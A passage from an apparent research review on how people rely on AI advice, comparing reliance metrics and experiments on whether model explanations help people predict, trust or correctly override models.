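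Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two separate rates for this reason:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the person changed to the model's right answer / all wrong first answers where the model was right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the person kept / all right first answers where the model was wrong

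These scores leave out every case in which the person and the model agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer could reflect either the person's own judgment or the model's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases for the same reason.

Suppose two people each answer 100 true-or-false questions, see the model's answers, and answer again. Each person gets 70 right at first, and the model gets 80 right. Each person and the model are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 10. On the other 30 they disagree, with the model right on 20 and the person right on 10. The cautious person switches to the model's answer on 10 of the 20 questions where the model is right and 2 of the 10 where it is wrong. The compliant person switches on 16 of the 20 and 5 of the 10.

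| | Cautious person | Compliant person |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the model | 82% | 91% |
| Switch fraction | 40% | 70% |
| Final answers that are right | 78% | 81% |
| RAIR | 50% | 80% |
| RSR | 80% | 50% |

The cautious person's over-reliance can be reported as 60%, 20% or 7%, depending on how a paper defines it. Many studies define it as the share of the model's wrong answers that people end up with, which here is 12 out of 20, or 60%. But the person had already given 10 of those answers before seeing any advice, and switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one in only 2 of the 10 cases where that was possible, or 20%. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide those 2 cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 7%.

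The trust coefficient does even worse here. If errors are symmetric, the cautious person's T is 1.33, which Schmidt and Biessmann would interpret as overtrust. T was already 1 before the person had seen any of the model's answers.

The two rates have weaknesses too. RAIR covers only questions that a person first got wrong. An expert gets fewer questions wrong, and those are probably harder, so a low RAIR may reflect the questions rather than the person. Each rate can also be based on very few questions. Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant 16 hotel reviews to classify as real or fake, with wrong advice on half of them, so each person's rate was based on about four reviews.

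Schemmer and colleagues say that reliance is appropriate overall only if the person with the model does better than either the person or the model alone. The compliant person meets this standard, with 81 right answers to the model's 80, while the cautious person fails with 78. These scores could suggest that the compliant person is better at judging the advice.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory shows that this conclusion would be wrong. Psychologists developed the theory to separate how well people can tell a signal from noise from how readily they report one. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements between a person and a model. The hit rate, HR, is how often the person follows right advice, and the false-alarm rate, FAR, is how often they follow wrong advice. Then:

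sensitivity d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

bias c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means a person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means the person tends to keep their own answer, and a negative c means they tend to accept the advice.

In a two-class task, the hit rate equals RAIR and the false-alarm rate equals 1 − RSR. The cautious person has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the compliant person has 80% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 0.84, so they are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but c is +0.42 for the cautious person and −0.42 for the compliant one. The compliant person gets more answers right only because the model is right in most of the disagreements.

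A shift in bias alone could also explain why explanations raised appropriate reliance in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = .387).

Measuring sensitivity can also change how a result is interpreted. Without explanations, participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment had an RSR of 71.87%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the participants' RAIR was 29.59%. Together, these scores mean that they followed about 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.04. The high RSR came mostly from participants keeping their own answers whether the model was right or wrong.

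In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people were similarly reluctant to adopt the model's answer but better at telling whether it was right. When the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63.

How much bias is best depends on the stakes. In the words of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), over-reliance is "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". A person should follow the advice when

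P(evidence | advice right) / P(evidence | advice wrong) > [P(advice wrong) / P(advice right)] × [cost of following wrong advice / cost of refusing right advice]

In the invented example, the model is wrong in 10 of the 30 disagreements. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the threshold is 0.5, so a person should follow the model unless the evidence against it is at least two to one. If following wrong advice is ten times as serious, the threshold is 5. The weighted total of mistakes is then 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 for the cautious person and 4 + 5 × 10 = 54 for the compliant person. An over-reliance score that ignores how serious each mistake is cannot be used to judge which person relies on the model more sensibly.

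The formulas for d′ and c assume two bell curves of equal width, and they give infinite values when a rate is 0% or 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total they are divided by, and does the same for false alarms. This correction can mislead when the two totals differ. Reader A from the earlier example, who accepted all 80 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, would get a d′ of about 0.5 despite not distinguishing between them. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which applies signal detection to recommender systems that explain themselves, uses an alternative called A′ that does not assume bell curves.

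A high d′ does not show whether a person understands the model or simply knows the subject.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed a contradiction in how researchers diagnose over-reliance. People with a model's help often do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests that they should rely on it more. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting the model's wrong advice, which suggests that they should rely on it less. The cautious person, for example, gets fewer answers right than the model, but accepts 12 of its wrong answers and rejects only 10 of its right ones.

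Guo and colleagues define reliance without any reference to who was right, as the probability of choosing the model's answer when it differs from one's own:

γ = P(final answer = model's answer | model's answer ≠ person's first answer)

They then compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the same first answer and the same advice, and always makes the best choice between the two answers. Four quantities matter:

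- the baseline R₀, the score from always following the model or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better
- the benchmark R, the ideal decision-maker's score
- the constrained benchmark Rᵐ, the ideal decision-maker's score if forced to follow the model as often as the real person did
- B, the real person's score

The gap between R and B splits into two parts, each divided by Δ = R − R₀, the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers:

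reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Suppose that 20 of the 30 disagreements in the example concern subjects the person knows little about, and that the model is right in 18 of them. The other 10 concern the person's own field, where the model is right only twice. Always following the model gives 20 right answers, so R₀ is 20. The ideal decision-maker follows it only on the unfamiliar subjects and gets 18 + 8 = 26 right answers, so Δ is 6.

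The cautious person followed the model 12 times and got 18 answers right. An ideal decision-maker who could follow it only 12 times would do so only on unfamiliar subjects and get 19.6 right on average. Of the 8 answers the cautious person lost, 6.4 came from following the model too rarely and 1.6 from following it in the wrong cases. The compliant person followed it 21 times and got 21 right, while an ideal decision-maker who followed it 21 times would get 25.4 right on average. Of the 5 answers the compliant person lost, only 0.6 came from following the model too often and 4.4 from following it in the wrong cases.

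| | Cautious person | Compliant person |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 6.4 / 6 = 1.07 | 0.6 / 6 = 0.10 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.6 / 6 = 0.27 | 4.4 / 6 = 0.73 |

Judging by these numbers, the cautious person would probably gain most from learning how accurate the model is, and the compliant person from learning where it fails. The two have the same d′ but different discrimination losses, because someone who rarely follows the model has fewer chances to follow it in the wrong cases.

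When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment with multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test, they found that people followed the AI slightly too often, but that following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. They suggest that explanations should include more information about where a model tends to be right, instead of only describing how it reaches its answers. In their framework, explanations can help real people get closer to the ideal decision-maker's performance but can't improve that ideal, because they contain no information beyond the case and the model's answer.

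It is hard to estimate what the ideal decision-maker could have known. If every case is a different text, the simplest calculation treats each outcome as predictable from its own text, because no pattern repeats. The ideal decision-maker then never picks the wrong answer when one of the two is right, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results and checked their conclusions with a more conservative method that groups similar cases.

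### What do researchers measure in practice?

Most studies use simpler scores than these. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported some form of over-reliance. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, eight reported how often people agreed with the model, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Only one used the weight of advice, and the review gives that formula with the numerator and denominator swapped.

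Raees and Papangelis sort the experiments into three groups by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten count all final decisions, including those where the person and the model agreed from the start. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and count only disagreements. The remaining two measure whether the technology dominates the person, for better or worse. Researchers express this as odds ratios instead of proportions, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains.

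They accept the simpler scores as descriptions of behaviour but not as evidence of appropriate reliance. They are equally wary of stated trust, since people may report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. Questionnaire answers can also fail to match how people use a system. Sun reports that in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people's stated reliance on the AI explained only about 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations.

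*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that compares trust and trustworthiness directly. It estimates each on a scale from 0 to 1 during a conversation and gives a warning if the gap becomes too large. Whether users adopted the chatbot's output made up 84.5% of the trust estimate, and their ratings made up the rest, so the estimate largely measured reliance. The trustworthiness estimate came from an observer who judged events in the conversation as good or bad signs. After fifteen sessions, Ding and colleagues concluded that the difference between two such scores was a poor criterion and that a system should use the underlying evidence instead.

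The experiments behind these measures are also narrow. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and few ran long enough to see reliance change with experience. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed set of answers, only one of them correct. RAIR, d′ and γ are all undefined when someone asks a language model for a draft, keeps two paragraphs and rewrites the third, because that person has neither followed nor rejected the model's advice.

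## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

The claim that people predict a model better with an explanation than without one is the first in the chain and the easiest to test. Researchers have tested it on models ranging from a few printed rules to the large language models of 2026. In studies with people, the gains have mostly been small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gains are larger when language models, rather than people, make the predictions.

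### Rules that people can read in full

The simplest case is a model short enough to print on one screen. A decision set is a list of separate if-then rules, such as "if the patient is coughing, prescribe antibiotics or vitamins". *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studied what makes such a list hard to use. The rules were for choosing meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The 600 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw the rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. They did not have to work out the output themselves, so the study tested verification.

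Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, recruited 900 people and added two tasks. In the first, participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, which is simulation in Lipton's strict sense. In the second, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would affect the correctness of a suggested recommendation.

Both teams complicated the rules in several ways and measured how much longer people took to answer correctly. The ranges cover the meal and medicine versions.

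| Added to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 s | 1.0–1.2 s |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.3–1.7 s | 1.6–2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 s | 5.9–6.0 s |
| One more repetition of a relevant term | 2.1–2.4 s | 0.9–1.9 s (within chance) |

A new concept here is a named intermediate step. For example, one rule might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule might use that name. People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the definition each time, although both teams had expected the names to help.

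Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no clear effects. Of the ten effects that Narayanan and colleagues estimated, only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy fell with more lines and rose with more new concepts. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly slowed them down. Participants took longer on questions about a changed fact than on simulation questions, and got fewer right. In the experiments on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer, and their odds of a right answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high.

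Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers could save money by using only the simulation task, because the same kinds of complexity mattered in all three tasks. That is reasonable for comparing two sets of rules, but a good simulation score would overstate how well people can answer "what if" questions about the same model.

People can evidently run a short model by hand if they have it in front of them and take their time. But Lage and colleagues dropped more than half of their recruits, nearly all for failing practice questions, so the 367 who remained were unusually good at such puzzles. Neither team tested a group without the rules, so the experiments show which rules are easier to use but not how much seeing them helps.

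### Predictions before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to isolate what explanations add. In some earlier studies, people saw an explanation of the same output that they had to predict. This can make the task trivial, because LIME displays an estimated probability for each class. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. Their forward test had four steps:

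1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true label and the model's output, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was right on half of the test inputs, so people could not reliably predict its output by giving the true answer. Half of the altered inputs kept their original output, so always predicting "no change" was not reliable either.

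The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and census records by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses across 39 tests. Each test used one of five explanation methods. LIME and the prototype model work as described earlier. Anchor finds a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model almost always gives the same output. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits to the input that eventually changes the model's output. Composite combines the other four.

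The table gives the change in simulation accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. One pair of columns divides the responses by type of data, and the other divides the same responses by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
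| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on census records and Prototype in the counterfactual test. Even if no method worked, about one in 20 would do so by chance, so neither result is strong evidence. The experiment was also too small to rule out that Composite raised accuracy on film reviews by as much as 15 points. It does not show that LIME works better on census records than on reviews, because the two gains differ by about 10 points, give or take 13.

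Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but some of it could come from practice. Participants were answering the same questions for the second time, and in the forward test they had also studied the examples twice. No comparison group went through both rounds without explanations.

One of their examples shows how an accurate explanation can still fail to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so people couldn't use it to predict the model's output without that word. The model rated the altered review as negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were right.

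Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. These ratings did not reliably predict whether the explanation helped. Raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 on census records. A useful relationship is possible within these intervals, but they don't justify using ratings in place of a test. On census records, Composite had the second-highest average rating, 5.10, and the smallest gain in accuracy.

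### Predicting an output and changing it

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned when they were tested. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people a better chance to learn. They had 173 crowd workers predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. People who judge the reviews themselves are only about 60% accurate. After each prediction, workers could edit the review and watch the model's output change. They saw the model's output for about 225 different texts on average, and test questions alternated with practice.

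Even so, no explanation clearly improved their predictions. Simulation accuracy was between 53% and 61% in every group. One model was linear, a kind researchers often consider interpretable by design, but seeing its coefficients during practice raised accuracy only from 53.1% to 54.5%.

The explanations made more difference when the workers had to change the output. Arora and colleagues asked them to reword each review so that the model became less confident in its classification, without altering the guest's experience. One group saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each class in a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, the neural network that classified the reviews. On test reviews, where they no longer had the list, these workers reversed 32% of BERT's classifications, compared with 12% for workers who had never seen an explanation. After adjustment for differences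 between sets of reviews, the gap was 19 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 27). Workers who had seen LIME's highlights had no such advantage over those who had seen no explanation.

The workers who had seen the list predicted BERT's output no better than the others. People who know a few influential words can push an output in one direction, but to predict it they must also weigh those words against all the others. Forward simulation can therefore miss knowledge that people can use. The editing task is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim first meant by counterfactual simulation, and it deserves more use.

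### When language models explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in plain words, which should be easier to apply to a new case than a list of weights. Hong and Roth tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For the study with people, they took 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and altered each in seven ways.

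The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered one. They then did the same with an explanation, which was either GPT-4's reasoning text or a justification written after the answer. They had to choose yes or no, even if they were guessing.

| How the question was altered | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
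|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed (such as "all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth give no confidence interval for the gain. If all the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be roughly five percentage points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. But participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

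People's accuracy depended far more on the type of alteration than on the explanation. One type reverses an assumption, so a question about whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan might become one about a world with seas 4,000 metres higher. People did worse than a coin flip on these questions, with or without an explanation. In the full set of questions, models kept their original answer about 47% to 50% of the time for the first four types of alteration in the table and 60% to 65% of the time for the other three. A person who expects the same answer again will therefore do better on the last three, and many participants wrote that they had reasoned this way.

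Participants' comments also suggest that an explanation is useful when it contains a fact that bears directly on the question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheap lunches, and a participant applied that fact to a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Another participant had to predict an answer after a condition had changed, but found nothing about it in the explanation. Persuasive details could also mislead participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to predict wrongly how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

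### Language models as the predictors

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, which they call judges. Explanations raised the average accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 points and that of the stronger, GPT-4.1, by about 15. These gains are much larger than the two points for people, but the scoring was different. A judge could decline to make a prediction, which counted as a wrong answer.

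The results for GPT-4's reasoning text, on new questions GPT-4 wrote, show how much this matters. The last row is recalculated with a coin flip in place of each declined prediction.

| | Weaker judge, without → with explanation | Stronger judge, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it made a prediction | 57% → 91% | 77% → 92% |
| Accuracy when it made one | 84% → 88% | 86% → 88% |
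| Reported accuracy | 48% → 81% | 66% → 81% |
| Accuracy with forced guesses | 69% → 85% | 78% → 85% |

Most of the reported gain came from judges making more predictions. If the judges had been forced to guess, the gain would have been roughly half as large, at 16 points for the weaker judge and 7 for the stronger. People gained one point on the same kind of question.

Explanations also helped the judges and people in different cases. With GPT-4's reasoning text, the stronger judge gained most on changed quantifiers (23 points) and least on added background facts (one point), while people gained most on added background facts. The judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so their scores are poor evidence of what people would learn.

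Scores from such judges can still help compare explanations. In Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), GPT-5 mini predicted how three smaller models would answer a question about a Wikipedia passage, given each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

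| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 points |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The most influential passage evidence, reworded by a language model | 2 points |
| The most influential word or words | −1 to +1 point |

The plain sentence from the passage did much better than a smoother rewording, so the benefit did not come from fluency. The weak result for single words is consistent with the poor results of word-based explanations in the experiments with people.

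Some of the gain from reasoning text may not come from learning about the model. In one published example, the follow-up question asks about an office that the passage never mentions, and the reasoning text points out that this office is missing, which more or less gives the predictor the answer. Hong and Roth also showed the judge reasoning text from a different model than the one being predicted. Text from Llama 3 raised accuracy in predicting the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own text.

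Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found something similar on a larger scale. They studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each altered case was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answers, with and without the self-explanation. To compare results with different starting points, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the most that anyone could have gained:

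normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. No explanation could bring it to 100%, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach 78%.

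Mayne and colleagues then replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain, which had been between 30% and 36%, fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take this consistent drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained, so most of it seems to come from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

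All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

### When do explanations help, and whom?

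Explanations seem to help most when the reason for one output also applies to the next case. Every census record has the same few features, so someone who learns how a model treats education can apply that to every later record, whereas a highlighted word in one film review may never appear in another. This would explain why LIME's best result came from census records and why Mayne and colleagues found reliable gains on similar data. In their study, the normalised gain was 43% for diabetes predictions but only 6% for moral dilemmas. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also mentions a 2025 finding that, when models write longer texts, explanations help more on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge.

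Explanations also help less when the predictor already does well without them, which is one reason the stronger judge gained less than the weaker one. A person who has watched a model for months may likewise learn little from its explanations.

The best-supported gain for people is 11 points, from LIME explanations on census records, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 20. The other estimates for explained outputs are mostly between −3 and +10 points, and few are distinguishable from zero. Gains are larger and more reliable when language models make the predictions, since they can compare every word of an explanation with the new case and retain what they have just read. None of these gains alone shows that the person or language model making the predictions understands the model being predicted.

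The participants in these experiments were students and crowd workers who had spent at most a few hours with a model. None of the experiments tested specialists on a model they used in their work. A doctor might get more from an explanation than a student does, because she knows which features matter and works with them every day, but these experiments did not measure how much more.

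## Do people who can predict a model trust it more, or rely on it better?

People's ability to predict a model better matters for trust only if they act on what they have learned. Testing this requires measuring prediction and reliance in the same experiment, which few researchers have done. The most thorough attempt is a 2021 paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants.

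### One model shown in four ways

In these apartment-pricing experiments, four groups used a linear model with either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and the model was either "clear", with its coefficients visible, or a "black box". In the first two experiments, a fifth group priced the apartments without a model.

To keep the groups comparable, the researchers used test apartments that both models priced the same to the nearest $100,000, with one exception. Everyone also saw all eight facts about every apartment, whichever model they had.

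In experiment 1, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For twelve more, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The closer their guess was to the model's prediction, the better they could simulate the model, and the closer their own estimate was to that prediction, the more closely they followed it.

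Ten of the twelve apartments were typical. The model was more accurate than the participants on these, so people would have done better to follow it more closely. The last two were unusual, and the model overpriced them. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of its $1.5 million price.

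| Experiment | Participants | Change from experiment 1 | Typical apartments: was the clear two-feature model followed more closely than the eight-feature black box? | Apartment 12: did people correct clear models less than black boxes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | No (p = 0.5) | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | No (p = 0.63) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model; no guessing | No | No |
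| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature model only; no guessing | – | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4, warning | 403 | As above, plus a warning about the odd layout | – | No (p = 0.996) |

People who saw the clear two-feature model predicted its prices much more accurately than the other groups did (t = −12.06 in experiment 1). But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs.

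Experiment 1 had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference (about 4% of the average price) in how closely people followed the model, so it could have missed a smaller one. Experiment 2 used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States and gave the same result. So did experiment 3, which instead measured reliance by the weight of advice.

In experiment 1, people rated their confidence in the model's prices 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale with the clear two-feature model than with the eight-feature black box, but they didn't rely on the clear model more. In experiment 2, the difference in confidence was much smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.303).

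There is one hint that failing to understand a model can lower reliance on it. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's prices, and on typical apartments they followed it the least. The researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and the effect on accuracy was small. In experiment 1, the four groups' average errors differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price. Poor prediction also doesn't always reduce reliance. People with black-box models were much worse at guessing the model's prices than people with the clear two-feature model, but they followed the model about as closely.

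These comparisons show that making a model much easier to predict doesn't necessarily change how much people rely on it. But they are all between groups, so they don't show whether the people within a group who predicted the model best also relied on it most.

### When the model was wrong

In the first two experiments, people with clear models stayed closer to the model's inflated price for apartment 12 than people with black boxes did. With the clear two-feature model, the average estimate in experiment 1 was $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's prediction. The researchers had expected clear models to help people notice the mistake, since anyone who can see that each bathroom adds $350,000 ought to see why the price is absurd.

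Apartment 11, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, gave weaker evidence in the same direction. In both experiments, people with clear models ended up with estimates further from its actual selling price than people with black boxes did. People with no model came closer than any group that had one.

Experiment 3 did not show this harm. The researchers first tried a short version in which people priced an apartment, saw the model and revised their price before moving on to the next. Those with the clear two-feature model began to give first estimates close to the model's before they had seen its price. They seem to have learned and adopted its rule, so the researchers could no longer tell how much they would have moved towards its advice. In the full experiment, people therefore priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model.

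Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why this change of order mattered:

- **Anchoring.** People tend to stay close to a number they have in front of them. In experiments 1 and 2, their guess of the model's price was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. Good simulators had guessed a price close to the inflated one. People with black boxes guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. In experiment 3, the number on the screen was their own first estimate.
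- **Overload.** Coefficients compete for attention with the facts about the apartment, so people may overlook the third bathroom. In experiment 3 they had already examined every apartment without the model.

If anchoring is part of the explanation, the proxy task itself caused some of the harm, because asking people to predict the model's output gave them a number that distorted their own judgement.

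In Experiment 4, participants no longer made their own guesses. Those with the clear model still did worse on apartment 12 and on a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, so anchoring on their own guesses can't fully explain the result. Half of the participants also saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. With the message, the gap between the clear and black-box models disappeared for apartment 12.

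The researchers think this supports overload, but the evidence is mixed. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the gap was no longer significant (p = 0.101), though a rough comparison of the test statistics suggests the gap may have shrunk only by chance. Overload also doesn't fit the first two experiments well. A clear model with two coefficients gives people much less to read than one with eight, yet the people who saw two gave the average estimate closest to the inflated price.

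A third possibility is that people accepted the price because the coefficients showed how the model reached it. Someone who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each can work out where the $1.5 million comes from, and may stop asking whether the price is sensible. The warning would have counteracted this too. None of the experiments recorded what people looked at or how they reasoned, so the evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

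The participants were lay people who briefly used one simple model. An estate agent would probably have noticed the three bathrooms without a warning. But the experiments are a clear counterexample to the idea that people who can predict a model will also know when to override it.

### Trust that changes while the model stays the same

Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust as trust that would change if the model's trustworthiness did. An experiment that changes only the display tests whether trust changes even when the model stays the same. If two groups trust the same model differently because they saw different displays, at least one group has the wrong amount of trust in it.

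People may reasonably trust a model more if the new display shows them evidence that the old one lacked, such as where the model is reliable. The most revealing comparison is therefore between displays with exactly the same information.

In 2024, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, made such a comparison. One display listed combinations of conditions, any of which was enough for a yes. The other gave points for each condition and said yes if the total was high enough. Suppose that a lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a steady job, savings and no missed payments. The same rule can look like this:

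- **Combinations:** approve if the applicant has a job and savings, or a job and no missed payments, or savings and no missed payments.
- **Points:** give one point for each condition and approve at two points or more.
- **Decimal points:** give 1.03, 0.97 and 1.11 points and approve at 1.9 or more.

In the experiment, people relied more on a points system than on the equivalent list of combinations, and they made more costly errors with it. When Skirzynski and colleagues replaced the whole-number points with decimals to make the system look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the list. Reliance depended on how simple the model looked, even though all three versions approve exactly the same people.

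An explanation can also raise trust in a model that doesn't deserve it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this in *How Do I Fool You?*, with a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They generated explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but cited other features. This is possible when features are correlated, as postcode and race are in a segregated city. Lakkaraju and Bastani reported that misleading explanations could increase trust 9.8-fold among participants with a legal background.

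Someone who learned such an explanation could score high on simulation accuracy, because the explanation matches the model's outputs, but they would still be wrong about the one thing that should have made them reject the model. Predicting outputs is therefore a poor test of trust when the contract is about how a model reaches its decisions.

Unchanged trust is not a failure in itself. On typical apartments, people in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments relied about equally on models that were equally accurate, which is what well-founded trust should look like, although all the groups relied on them too little. What matters more is whether an explanation helps people distinguish a good model from a bad one. If T is the average trust in each group, the improvement is

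[T(good, explained) − T(bad, explained)] − [T(good, unexplained) − T(bad, unexplained)]

In this invented example, trust runs from 0 to 100:

| | Good model | Bad model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Explanation A | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Explanation B | 65 | 35 | 30 |

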